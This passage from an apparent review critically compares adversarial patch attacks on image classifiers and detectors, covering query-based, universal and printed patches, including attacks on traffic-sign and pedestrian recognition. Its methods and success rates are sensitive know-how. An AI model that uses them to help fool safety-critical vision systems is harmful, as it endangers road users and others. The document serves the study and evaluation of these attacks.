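1. Try 25 random strokes, keep the one that leaves the true class with the lowest probability, and repeat until the strokes cover a set share of the image.
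2. Take out one stroke at a time, try 25 random replacements, and keep a replacement only if it is better.

The second phase contributes most when the area is small. In a test on ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at the 2% setting.

The table gives the untargeted success rates with a limit of 10,000 queries, followed by the mean number of queries in brackets.

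| Attack and area setting | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE, 1% | 92.8% (1,469) | 100.0% (231) | 95.8% (1,106) |
| IMPACT, 1% | 90.0% (1,518) | 94.6% (1,310) | 88.4% (1,652) |
| Patch-RS, 1% | 88.2% (1,990) | 92.4% (1,562) | 86.2% (2,175) |
| TPA, 1% | 51.0% (5,705) | 56.2% (5,204) | 48.4% (5,854) |
| STROKE, 2% | 98.4% (796) | 100.0% (176) | 95.2% (1,131) |
| IMPACT, 2% | 96.4% (1,044) | 95.2% (1,069) | 95.0% (1,157) |
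| Patch-RS, 2% | 93.6% (1,408) | 94.4% (1,191) | 91.8% (1,524) |
| TPA, 2% | 57.0% (5,091) | 59.8% (4,777) | 55.2% (5,237) |

STROKE has the highest success rate in every column, though on ViT-B/16 at 2% it leads IMPACT by only 0.2 points. In targeted attacks at 2%, STROKE reached 80.0% on VGG-16 and 70.8% on ViT-B/16, compared with 35.4% and 48.2% for IMPACT. IMPACT was ahead on ResNet-50, with 57.8% against 43.0%. Patch-RS reached 17.8% to 30.8% on the three networks, with a fifth of the queries that Croce and colleagues allowed for targeted attacks.

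Only the STROKE rows come from new experiments. *STROKE* copies the other figures from the IMPACT paper and acknowledges that the runs are not fully matched. Its appendix adds reruns of Patch-RS on four networks, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and its main text includes one rerun of IMPACT, on ResNet-50 at 2%. It does not rerun TPA, any attack on VGG-16, or any targeted attack on ImageNet.

The Patch-RS reruns had success rates close to the copied ones at 2%, but 4 to 5 points lower at 1%. The query counts differ more. On ViT-B/16, the reruns needed 3,589 queries at 1% and 2,915 at 2%, while the copied figures are 2,175 and 1,524.

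Several groups have now tested the older attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, so we can put their untargeted results side by side.

| Test | Patch area | Patch-RS | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 0.8% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| IMPACT paper, as copied in *STROKE* | 1% | 88.2% | 51.0% |
| *STROKE*, rerun | 1% | 83.3% | – |
| IMPACT paper, as copied in *STROKE* | 2% | 93.6% | 57.0% |
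| *STROKE*, rerun | 2% | 92.4% | – |
| Williams and Li | 3.2% | 84.1% | 61.0% |

TPA improves steadily with area across three groups, which makes its low success rate with a limited area quite credible. Patch-RS also improves until the last row, where it did 8 to 10 points worse with the largest patch than others had found with 2% of the image. The images, network weights and settings may differ, and I would not read much into a gap of a few points between papers, but this one is large enough to weaken CamoPatch's claim to beat Patch-RS. CamoPatch's 90.0% is also below what Patch-RS achieved elsewhere with a smaller patch.

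### Run times

The rerun on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting used the same images, graphics processor and way of counting queries for all three attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |

STROKE is about 100 times faster than IMPACT, even though both need almost the same number of queries. Nearly all of IMPACT's running time must therefore go to its own calculations rather than to running the classifier.

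The difference matters to someone testing many networks on their own hardware, but it would matter much less to an attacker who has to wait for a remote service. If each response took a tenth of a second and the attacker sent one image at a time, STROKE would need about 80 seconds, IMPACT about 106 and Patch-RS about 156.

### How much of the image does STROKE cover?

Patch-RS changes exactly the permitted area of every image. The 1% and 2% settings for STROKE are less strict, because the attack keeps adding strokes until the *average* area over a batch of images reaches the threshold. Images that already fool the classifier receive no more strokes but still count towards the average.

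If STROKE fools the classifier on 80 of 100 images after covering 0.5% of each, it can keep adding strokes to the other 20 until they are 8% covered, because the average coverage is then (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 8)/100 = 2%. A limit on the number of strokes could stop it earlier, but the paper gives no value for that limit. It also doesn't report the area covered, even in the appendix.

For VGG-16, the covered area can be roughly estimated from the query counts. At the 2% setting, each stroke covers about 48 pixels and the attack adds one every 25 queries. With a mean of 176 queries, it used at most about eight strokes per image on average, which cover 0.8% of the image. If all 500 images were in one batch, the average never came near 2%, so the threshold never restricted the attack. STROKE probably covered less of a typical image than Patch-RS did, but an image that took 1,000 queries could have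 ended up with 40 strokes covering 3.8%.

If an attacker had only one photo, the average area covered would be the area covered on that photo, so STROKE would have to stop adding strokes at 2% coverage and start replacing them. Its success rate on difficult images would probably be lower than in the table.

*STROKE* also counts queries in rounds, with each round testing at most one candidate for every image still under attack. For a single image, a round is practically the same as a query, so this has little effect on the averages. The success rate counts every image for which the attack fooled the classifier at some point, though the final version may not fool it. After a success, the attack finishes its current set of 25 candidates and may replace the successful image with one where the true class has a lower probability but still ranks first.

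The biggest difference from Patch-RS is that the strokes can lie anywhere in the image instead of forming one patch. Covering 2% of an image takes at least 21 strokes. Their exact shape seems to matter little, since attacks using small circles still succeeded on 96.8% of the images on ResNet-50. Being able to spread the changes out may explain much of the advantage.

The scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS is a useful comparison, although *STROKE* doesn't include it. By changing 150 pixels, or 0.3% of the image, Croce and colleagues fooled both of their networks on every image, with an average of 171 queries on VGG and 359 on ResNet. At the 2% setting, STROKE needed 176 queries on VGG-16 and 796 on ResNet-50, and it failed on 1.6% of the ResNet-50 images.

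## Universal patches: tests on unseen images and other models

The attacks compared so far run a new search for every image and score each change to the patch only by its effect on that image, so the final patch is fitted to those exact pixels. For example, if the patch sits beside a cat's ear, the classifier responds to the edges of the ear and the patch together. A second photo of the same cat, taken one step to the left, no longer contains that combination. An attacker who wants to print a sticker or publish a patch for others needs one that works on photos that haven't been taken yet.

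### The universal objective

Brown and colleagues replaced the single image with an average over many. In their notation, A(p, x, l, t) is the image x after the attacker has transformed the patch p by t (a rotation and a change of scale) and pasted it at location l. They look for the patch

p̂ = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over images x from a training set X, transformations t from a range T, and locations l anywhere in the image. This technique is a variant of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had developed to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Averaging over images as well makes the patch universal.

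The search can't compute this average over every combination, so it estimates the average from samples. Each step draws some images, pastes the patch into each at a random angle, size and place, and adjusts the patch by gradient descent. Over many steps, patch details that help in most photos build up, while a detail that helps in only one photo grows slightly in one step and fades in the following ones.

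The logarithm makes the search favour patches that work consistently across photos. Suppose the classifier gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 on three photos and 0.001 on a fourth with patch A, and 0.60 on all four with patch B. A has the higher average probability, 0.74 against 0.60, but its average logarithm is lower, −1.73 against −0.51. The search therefore ranks B, which fools the classifier on all four photos, above A.

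### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four ways of getting a classifier to answer "toaster":

- a patch trained on all five networks and tested on the same five
- a patch trained and tested on a single network
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, which played no part in the training
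- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control

Each patch was pasted at random positions into 400 random test images, at a range of patch sizes. With 400 images, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Success depended heavily on patch size. Brown and colleagues note that a universal patch for a chosen class has to be much larger than an untargeted patch made for one image. When the patch covered about 5% of the image, success was low, and Croce and colleagues liken it to their own transfer tests, in which the classifier predicted the target class at most 3.3% of the time. The optimised patches still did far better than the toaster picture, so the classifier was responding to more than the presence of a toaster.

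Their explanation is that a photo may show several objects although only one label counts as correct, so a network learns to name the most salient object. A patch can be more salient to the network than any real object. The weak result for the toaster picture is consistent with this explanation but isn't a direct test of it.

They also printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified a photo of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch can therefore still work after being printed and photographed, but VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make this one, so the test doesn't show that it works on an unknown classifier.

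The attack worked less well on an unknown classifier, another developer's image-recognition app called Demitasse. The printed patch sometimes succeeded, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the printed colours, which they hadn't optimised for. They give no success rate for printed patches and advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Their results therefore don't fully support their claims that the attack works "regardless of the scale or location" and needs no knowledge of the type of classifier.

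### Universal patches from random search

Training on surrogate networks was the usual way to make a universal patch without access to the victim's gradients. Croce and colleagues made theirs by querying the victim itself. Their universal version of Patch-RS works as follows:

1. Draw 30 training images and a random position in each.
2. Propose a change to the patch, paste the new version into all 30 images, and keep it only if the target class's summed cross-entropy falls. Do this 10,000 times.
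3. Draw 30 new images and positions and continue with the same patch, for ten rounds in all.

The attack no longer searches for a position, because the patch has to work in any position. Changing the images and positions keeps the patch from overfitting to the first 30 images.

Croce and colleagues made 50 × 50 patches for ten random target classes. They pasted each one into 500 images at 100 random positions per image, which gives 50,000 tests per patch. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target class.

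| Universal 50 × 50 patch, targeted | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Random search with Square Attack's updates | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| Random search with SignHunter's updates | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Gradient estimation | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| Transfer from the other network | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Exact gradients on the attacked network | 99.6% | 94.9% |

(ZO-AdaMM also estimates gradients from queries, but adapts its step sizes as it goes.)

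Patch-RS and the version with Square Attack's updates perform about equally well. Their success rates on VGG differ by 2.1 points, which means little because the rates vary between random seeds by 1.3 points for Patch-RS and 3.6 points for the other version. The refinements that gave Patch-RS a small advantage on image-specific patches have no visible benefit for universal patches.

Success rates differ widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. On ResNet, "digital clock" patches succeeded in 92.5% of tests and "colobus" (a monkey) patches in none. Without the digital clock, the ResNet average would fall from 30.4% to 23.5%. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong class the model outputs could choose an easy one. Results also depend on the random seed. On VGG, the "polecat" patches averaged 47.1% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 32.3 points. An attacker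 with enough queries would therefore run the search several times and keep the best patch.

### How many queries a universal patch takes

The main text of the paper gives a budget of 100,000 queries, while its appendix gives 100,000 iterations of 30 queries each, or 3 million in total. The two figures count different things. For ZO-AdaMM, the appendix counts each random variation of the patch as one query, so a "query" in this experiment is one candidate patch tried on the whole batch. If a query is one submitted image, as in the image-specific tests, each universal patch took 3 million queries.

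Making the universal patch takes 60 times as many queries as the limit for a targeted image-specific attack. However, targeted Patch-RS with a 40 × 40 patch used an average of 22,912 queries on each image on VGG, with a similar success rate (72.7%). The universal patch takes fewer queries in total after about 130 images, though it is about one and a half times as large.

### New images are easy, new networks are hard

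The last two rows of the table above use the same kind of patch, which Croce and colleagues optimised with exact gradients on 200 training images and then tested on new images. These universal patches nearly always worked on the network that had supplied the gradients, but almost never on the other network. For example, a patch made on VGG produced the target class in 99.6% of tests on VGG and 0.0% on ResNet. The patches that Yang and colleagues made on VGG19 also failed on other networks.

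Training a patch on several networks at once should help it work on other models. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made patches in *ImageNet-Patch*, each 50 × 50 pixels and for a different target class, so that others could test a classifier without running an attack. They optimised each patch on three older or smaller networks together, using only 20 training images. During training, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 test images and ran the resulting 50,000 images through 127 models. The table shows the three training networks and three unseen ones.

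| Network | In training? | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target class returned | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
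| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |

Pintor and colleagues describe this as successful generalisation to unseen models, which is fair for untargeted attacks. Accuracy on the unseen networks fell by 20 to 28 points, which corresponds to success rates of roughly 27% to 41%. But the patches were optimised for targeted attacks, and they mostly failed at those.

The last column shows that the attack didn't fail completely. The target appeared in the top five on about a third of the images for GoogLeNet and Inception v3, compared with about 0.5% for a class picked at random. The unseen networks do respond to the target in the patch, but too weakly to outweigh the real object. A larger patch might be enough, which would fit Brown and colleagues' finding that success grows with size.

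Newer networks trained on far more data than ImageNet were harder to fool. Pintor and colleagues examined three of them in detail. The accuracy of the best one fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%, and it classified 0.8% of the images as the target class.

### Why several training networks help

A gradient search uses whatever lowers the loss fastest on the network that supplies the gradients. Some of that is peculiar to one set of weights. The rest also exists in other networks, since they learned to recognise the same classes from the same photos. A search on a single network has no means of separating the two. Pintor and colleagues instead add up the losses of M networks with weights θ₁ to θ_M:

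min_δ E_{A∼T} [ Σ_m Σ_j L(x_j ⊕ Aδ, y_t; θ_m) ]

Here δ is the patch, A a random rotation and shift, x_j a training image, ⊕ the pasting operation and y_t the target class. Suppose one change to the patch would lower the loss by 3 on the first network but raise it by 1 on the second, while another change would lower it by 2 on both. A search on the first network alone would choose the first change, but a search on the summed loss would choose the second, which lowers the sum by 4 instead of 2. The second change is also more likely to work on a third network, because it has already worked on two.

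Training a patch on three networks weakens its attack on those networks. The three-network patches produced the target class on 25.6% to 61.0% of images, whereas the single-network patches of Croce and colleagues reached 94.9% and 99.6%. Having a tenth as many training images and having to withstand rotation probably also weakened the three-network patches.

On unseen networks, the three-network patches reached 1.7% to 10.6%, and the single-network patches 0.0% to 3.3%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two papers used different networks and target classes, and neither included both kinds of training. The clearest comparisons come from pixel-level attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates on unseen networks of 80.5% to 81.4% for individual attacks and 92.3% for an ensemble attack, all on medical images.

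The choice of training networks matters as well as their number. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) finds that adding networks raises success, but that an ensemble of only convolutional networks does notably worse against vision transformers. In a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the basic ensemble attack, made on four convolutional networks, succeeded on 99.4% to 100% of images on those four, but on 32.2%, 52.6%, 65.3% and 67.5% on four transformer-based networks.

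This may explain some of the modest results for patches. Brown and colleagues' five networks included both VGG16 and VGG19, which are so similar that the second probably added little. If the held-out network was one of these two, the other was among the training networks, which made the test easier than it sounds.

### PatchMap: what a search over positions adds

An attacker using a universal patch whose content is fixed can still choose where to put it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* measures how much placement matters. Its dataset, PatchMap, records a standard ResNet-50's predictions with one of two ImageNet-Patch patches ("plate" or "electric guitar") at each of 12,544 positions on a grid with two-pixel steps. Testing 2,000 images with both patches at three sizes took 150.5 million forward passes.

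(The number actually run was probably nearer 118 million, since a 50 × 50 patch fits inside the image at only 7,744 of those positions. The paper itself also gives a figure of 110 million after leaving out the rest.)

The table gives the untargeted success rates at a random position and at the best position for each image.

| Patch size | Patch area | Plate: random | Plate: best | Guitar: random | Guitar: best |
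|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 32% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | – | 69% | – | 71% |

Choosing the best position for the large patches nearly triples the guitar's success rate and more than doubles the other patch's. The guitar succeeds less often than the other patch at a random position but more often when each is at its best position, so tests with random placement can misrank patches for an attacker who can search for the best position.

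Searching for a position requires queries to the victim model, but no gradients or changes to the patch. Trying every position for a 50 × 50 patch takes up to 7,744 queries per image, within the limit of 10,000 used for image-specific attacks. Many images would take far fewer, since about a third are already misclassified with the patch at a random position.

I would treat the figures for the smallest patch with caution. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.2% of the image (the paper says 2%), and nobody optimised the patches for that size. Yet its success rate at the best position, about 70%, is close to the 79.5% that Patch-RS achieved on a ResNet-50 with four times the area and freely optimised content. With more than 11,000 positions to try, almost any small patch may fool the classifier at one of them. Testing a plain grey patch at every position would show how much the adversarial content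 contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test. The results for the large patches (84% and 94%) are also identical to those from the 50-image pilot test used to choose the two patches.

Most of the vulnerable positions lie on the object, but large parts of the object are not especially vulnerable. A dog's head, for example, is more vulnerable than its body. In LOAP's CIFAR-10 heatmaps, patches worked at nearly every permitted position, but LOAP could adapt the patch's content to each position.

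### Choosing a position without queries

The paper uses the link between objects and vulnerable positions to place a patch without querying the victim. A separate network, DeepLab-v3+, estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object. The attacker slides the patch over this probability map and picks the position where the covered probabilities have the highest sum.

The abstract claims a gain of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed positions. The results for the large plate patch are lower:

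| Plate patch, 50 × 50 | Random | Fixed | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 38% | 34% | 42% |

On these four networks, guided placement gains an average of 13 points over the fixed position but only 6 over a random one. The fixed position is a poor baseline because it does worse than random placement. For the other patches and sizes, the paper reports average gains of 2.4 to 5.8 points over random placement.

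Guided placement therefore gives a small improvement without queries. On ResNet-50, it raises the plate patch from 39% to 46%, while the best position would reach 84%. The remaining 38 points depend on details of the image and the network that a map of objects doesn't contain, so an attacker would have to find them with queries.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

These patch tests mostly use convolutional networks, but many current systems use vision transformers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, applied a patch method developed for convolutional object detectors to four transformers that they had trained to classify whether an image contains people. The patches made the transformers miss the person in 40.0% to 99.97% of the images.

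Cools and colleagues show that a method for making adversarial patches works on transformers as well as convolutional networks, but their experiment is little evidence for their conclusion that the patches themselves transfer from one to the other. They list a separate number of training steps for each target, which means that they optimised a patch on every transformer they attacked. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide a person, and they report no results for a plain patch of that size. The paper's only example of a finished patch used on a different network is one photo, in which the probability of "person" fell from 99.35% to 30.28%.

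CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify images using any list of labels. It turns the image and each label into vectors and chooses the label whose vector is closest to the image's. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tests patches on CLIP with ImageNet's classes as the labels. The plate patch, made using three small convolutional networks, fooled CLIP on 44% of images when placed at random positions, slightly more than the 39% for ResNet-50.

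Patch size hardly affected the results on CLIP, which casts doubt on whether the attack transferred. At a quarter of the area, the plate patch still fooled CLIP on 37% of images, while its success rate on ResNet-50 fell by half, to 19%. The guitar and typewriter patches lost only two or three percentage points on CLIP when they shrank. If CLIP were responding to the adversarial pattern, the smaller patches should have been clearly weaker. Its answers may simply be easy to disturb when it has to choose among 1,000 similar labels, and any foreign object might fool it.

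*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests transfer within the CLIP family, though on infrared images. It optimises a universal patch on one surrogate model and applies it unchanged to four victim models: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded on that model in 94.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and their average success across victim models was 31.2% to 50.9%. Patches made on Meta-CLIP averaged only 12.7% to 28.0%, so transfer depends heavily on the choice of surrogate, even among models of the same kind.

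These rates are well above the 0.0% to 3.3% between VGG and ResNet, perhaps because the CLIP models are more alike in design and training. But patches don't always transfer between related models. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene and finds that a patch is practically useful only against the network it was trained on. A patch trained on PIDNet-L, a convolutional network, lowered that network's score from 0.90 to 0.79 but barely affected the other convolutional networks or the one transformer tested.

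## Printed patches and the case that patches are more deployable than pixel-level attacks

Most experiments described so far paste the patch into an image file. An attacker who can edit the file doesn't particularly need a patch, because they can use a pixel-level attack to change every pixel slightly. Patches become attractive when the attacker can't edit the file and can only change what the camera sees. Rao and colleagues write that visible attacks such as patches "can easily be printed and applied in the physical world", and conclude that they are more practical than imperceptible ones.

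The full argument has four steps:

1. An attacker can print a patch and place it in a scene like any other object, without access to the image file.
2. The attacker doesn't need to control anything else in the image.
3. A patch changes colours strongly, so its effect should survive a printer and a camera better than faint noise does.
4. If the patch is universal, the attacker doesn't need to know the image in advance.

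### What each attacker must control

Pixel-level attacks sometimes work outside the computer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, found that some whole-image perturbations still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed.

Printed noise is difficult to use mainly because it has to cover the whole picture. The attacker has to supply that picture, for example as a poster that fills the camera's view, which could work against a system that reads printed photos. To make a camera misread a real banana on a real table, the attacker would have to alter the banana, the table and the wall behind it, whereas Brown and colleagues needed only a sticker on the table.

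An attacker can also change the whole image by covering the camera lens with a semi-transparent sticker, but has to get to the camera to do so. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, mentions such stickers, as well as projectors and lasers that shine light on a sign.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know beforehand |
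|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level noise in a file | The file on its way to the classifier | Usually the exact image |
| Pixel-level noise on paper | Everything the camera sees | The picture on the paper |
| Semi-transparent sticker on the lens | The camera | Roughly what the camera will see |
| Image-specific patch | One spot in the scene | The photo the camera will take |
| Patch for one known object | One spot on or near the object | The object, but not the exact view |
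| Universal patch | One spot in the scene | Nothing about the particular image |

All three kinds of patch require less control over the scene than printed noise does. But an image-specific patch requires as much advance knowledge as most noise added to an image file, so only some patches require both less control and less advance knowledge.

A patch doesn't always need to be fully universal, though. Road signs follow a standard design, so an attacker knows almost exactly what the sign will look like, and the patch only has to work across changes in viewpoint and lighting.

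An attacker who controls only one spot also doesn't control the camera, so the patch has to be in the frame, unobstructed and large enough, when the system takes its picture.

### Printed attacks on traffic-sign classifiers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) misled a sign classifier by putting printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs. According to Ji and colleagues, Eykholt's team was the first to study the robustness of such classifiers and designed the stickers by modelling the changes that a physical setting could plausibly produce.

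Ji and colleagues hide their own attack in a thin ring along the edge of the sign. The ring is about 5 pixels wide in a 128 × 128 image and covers less than 10% of it on average. A network generates the ring's content, using expectation over transformation to prepare it for different views. The attack keeps colour values between 32 and 223 on the 0 to 255 scale because printers reproduce extreme values inaccurately.

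For the physical test, they attacked the sign classifier GTSRB-CNN with full access to its weights, printed the attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight. They took 18 photos per sign, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, from straight ahead and from 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photos to the sign and ran them through GTSRB-CNN and three networks they had not used to make the patches. All four networks classified photos of the unaltered signs correctly.

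| Network | Access during the attack | Success rate on photos |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | Full | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | None | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | None | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | None | 43.3% |

These results are good evidence that a pattern optimised on a computer can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They are weaker evidence that a sticker would work on a real sign, because the printout showed the whole sign with the ring already in place. Ji and colleagues therefore controlled everything in the cropped image, much like an attacker who prints a picture with noise all over it.

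The printed signs also appear to come from attacks that had already worked digitally. If so, 78.3% is the share of those attacks that still worked after printing. The digital attack on GTSRB-CNN succeeded on at most 84.1% of images, so an attacker starting with an arbitrary sign might expect a success rate of about 66%.

(The test was probably small. All four rates are multiples of one sixtieth, after rounding. With 18 photos per sign, the smallest test that could produce them is 180 photos of ten signs.)

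### Distance and angle

The success rate against GTSRB-CNN fell with distance but stayed about the same at all three angles. These angles were easy because a flat sign looks only 3% narrower from 15 degrees to the side than from straight ahead, whereas at 60 degrees it would look half as wide.

The distances were also short. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so the printout at 1.5 m looks as large as a real sign 60 cm wide would at 4.3 m, and a car has to read the sign from much further away than that.

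Distance weakens a patch in two ways. If the classifier receives the whole photo, the patch covers less of it as the camera moves back. A sticker that covers 5% of the image at 1 m covers 1.25% at 2 m and 0.2% at 5 m. The camera also records the patch in less detail. Ji and colleagues cropped every photo to the sign, which kept the ring's share of the image roughly constant, so the loss of detail probably explains most of the drop.

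Most other recent tests of printed patches use object detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers, but they cover a wider range of conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with 540 frames from a phone camera. The patch did much less damage at longer distances. The detector's average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds objects, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m.

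*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed 24 × 24 cm patches worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 m and from straight ahead, and the paper calls their success at 30 degrees to either side acceptable. With 20 trials, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

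Some detection failures at a distance are not caused by the patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tests patches on cut-out figures of people and includes figures with no patch or a random patch as controls. The detector also found these control figures less reliably when the camera moved away. Without the controls, researchers could attribute mistakes to the adversarial patch that the detector would have made anyway. The trained patches also tended to lose their effect with distance, and the paper describes the performance of physical attacks as erratic.

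*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports every outcome of a very small test, so the test can still be informative. It used a single patch, optimised entirely in simulation, to try to stop a detector from recognising a bottle. Without the patch, the detector returned "bottle" with a confidence above 0.90.

| Bottle | Distance | Angle | Detector's answer with the patch |
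|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm | 0° | Chair (0.59) |
| Original | 50 cm | 10° | TV monitor (0.35) |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm | 0° | Bottle (0.41), wrong position |
| New bottle 2 | 54 cm | 0° | Bottle (0.81), wrong position |

The paper counts all four as effects of the patch, which is reasonable for a detector because it also has to locate the object. Against a classifier, the last two would be failed attacks, since the predicted label was still "bottle". The patch changed the label only for the bottle it was made for.

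Lighting is the least tested condition. Ji and colleagues tested only in daylight, so their results don't show how the patches perform at dusk, in headlights or in the rain.

### Printer colours, camera noise and blur

Better equipment doesn't remove the difference between a digital patch and a printed one. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with prints from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, and the colours still differed. Most pixels also changed from one capture to the next of the same motionless scene.

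The paper concludes that attackers must optimise their patches in the physical world to be sure of success. That is right if we take "sure" literally, but Ji and colleagues optimised theirs on a computer and most of the printed signs still fooled the classifier. They did prepare for printing, though, and a patch made without such preparation may do much worse.

Strong colours help a patch survive colour errors. If a printer and a camera together shift each colour value by up to 20 steps out of 255, noise limited to 8 steps could easily disappear. A patch value that the attacker raised from 60 to 220 would still end up between 200 and 240.

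Faint noise may still keep its effect, because it changes far more values than a patch does. Changing all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image by 8 steps each adds up to about 1.2 million steps, roughly eight times the 154,000 steps from changing the 1,200 values of a 20 × 20 patch by 128 each. In a linear classifier that gives all the values equal weight, the faint noise would have the larger effect, and random camera errors would largely cancel out across so many values. Real networks are not linear, but this may help explain why some printed noise survives.

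Strong colours don't protect a patch against blur. A camera that is slightly out of focus averages neighbouring pixels. If a noise pattern alternately raises and lowers pixel values by 8 steps, the average change is zero. A patch of alternating black and white pixels turns grey in the same way. A pattern survives blur if its areas of colour are larger than the region over which the camera averages. Moving the camera back has a similar effect to blur, because each camera pixel then covers more of the patch.

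Patches with a coarser structure seem to work better in print. The patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* consist of superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. These patches had a stronger effect than a standard adversarial patch at most of the tested viewing angles.

The contribution of printable colours is less clear. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tests patches for cameras that look almost straight down, and limits the patches to ink colours measured from a printer. The paper considers the idea that such a palette is less vivid and steers the search towards coarser patterns, which survive imaging better. Its experiment supports the narrower finding that the palette's arrangement matters more than its summary statistics.

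The physical part of that study used a diecast model vehicle under indoor light. According to the paper, the test can't separate the effects of the printer, the simulated lighting and the difference between a model indoors and a real vehicle outdoors. Many printed tests have this problem, so when a patch fails, it is often unclear whether the attacker needs better ink, a coarser pattern or a larger patch.

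The claim that patches survive a camera better than faint noise is plausible, but these tests don't measure it directly. Ji and colleagues compared their attack with a pixel-level attack only on digital images. A direct test would be to take attacks of both kinds that are equally successful before printing, print them on the same paper, and photograph them with the same camera.

### Visible patches and faint ones

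One objection is that people can see a patch. Ji and colleagues point out that an attacker has to install a physical patch beforehand and leave it there, which gives people time to notice it. On traffic signs, the most effective patches often cover the number or arrow that drivers look at first.

However, a physical patch can be visible as long as it looks harmless, as a sticker on a lamp post usually does. Some designs resemble graffiti. Others, such as CamoPatch and the ring of Ji and colleagues, are meant to match their surroundings.

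*IAP* goes further and tries to make the patch imperceptible, partly by preserving the pixels' base colour as it updates them. The patches measure 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The table compares them with the visible patches of Brown and colleagues in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with "toaster" as the target. Similarity is measured by SSIM inside the patch only, and identical images score 1.

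| Network | IAP: success | IAP: similarity | Visible patch: success | Visible patch: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.1% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 0.94 | 99.1% | 0.010 |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 99.6% | 0.98 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| Swin Transformer Base | 99.4% | 0.97 | 97.9% | 0.003 |

The faint patches are about as successful as the visible ones, but they need a large area. On Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer, the success rate was 72.2% with a patch covering 2% of the image and at least 90.7% with one covering 4% or more. A larger patch is also harder to see, because the changes spread over more pixels. The standard IAP patch has almost 18 times the area of the 20 × 20 patch that Croce and colleagues used for untargeted attacks.

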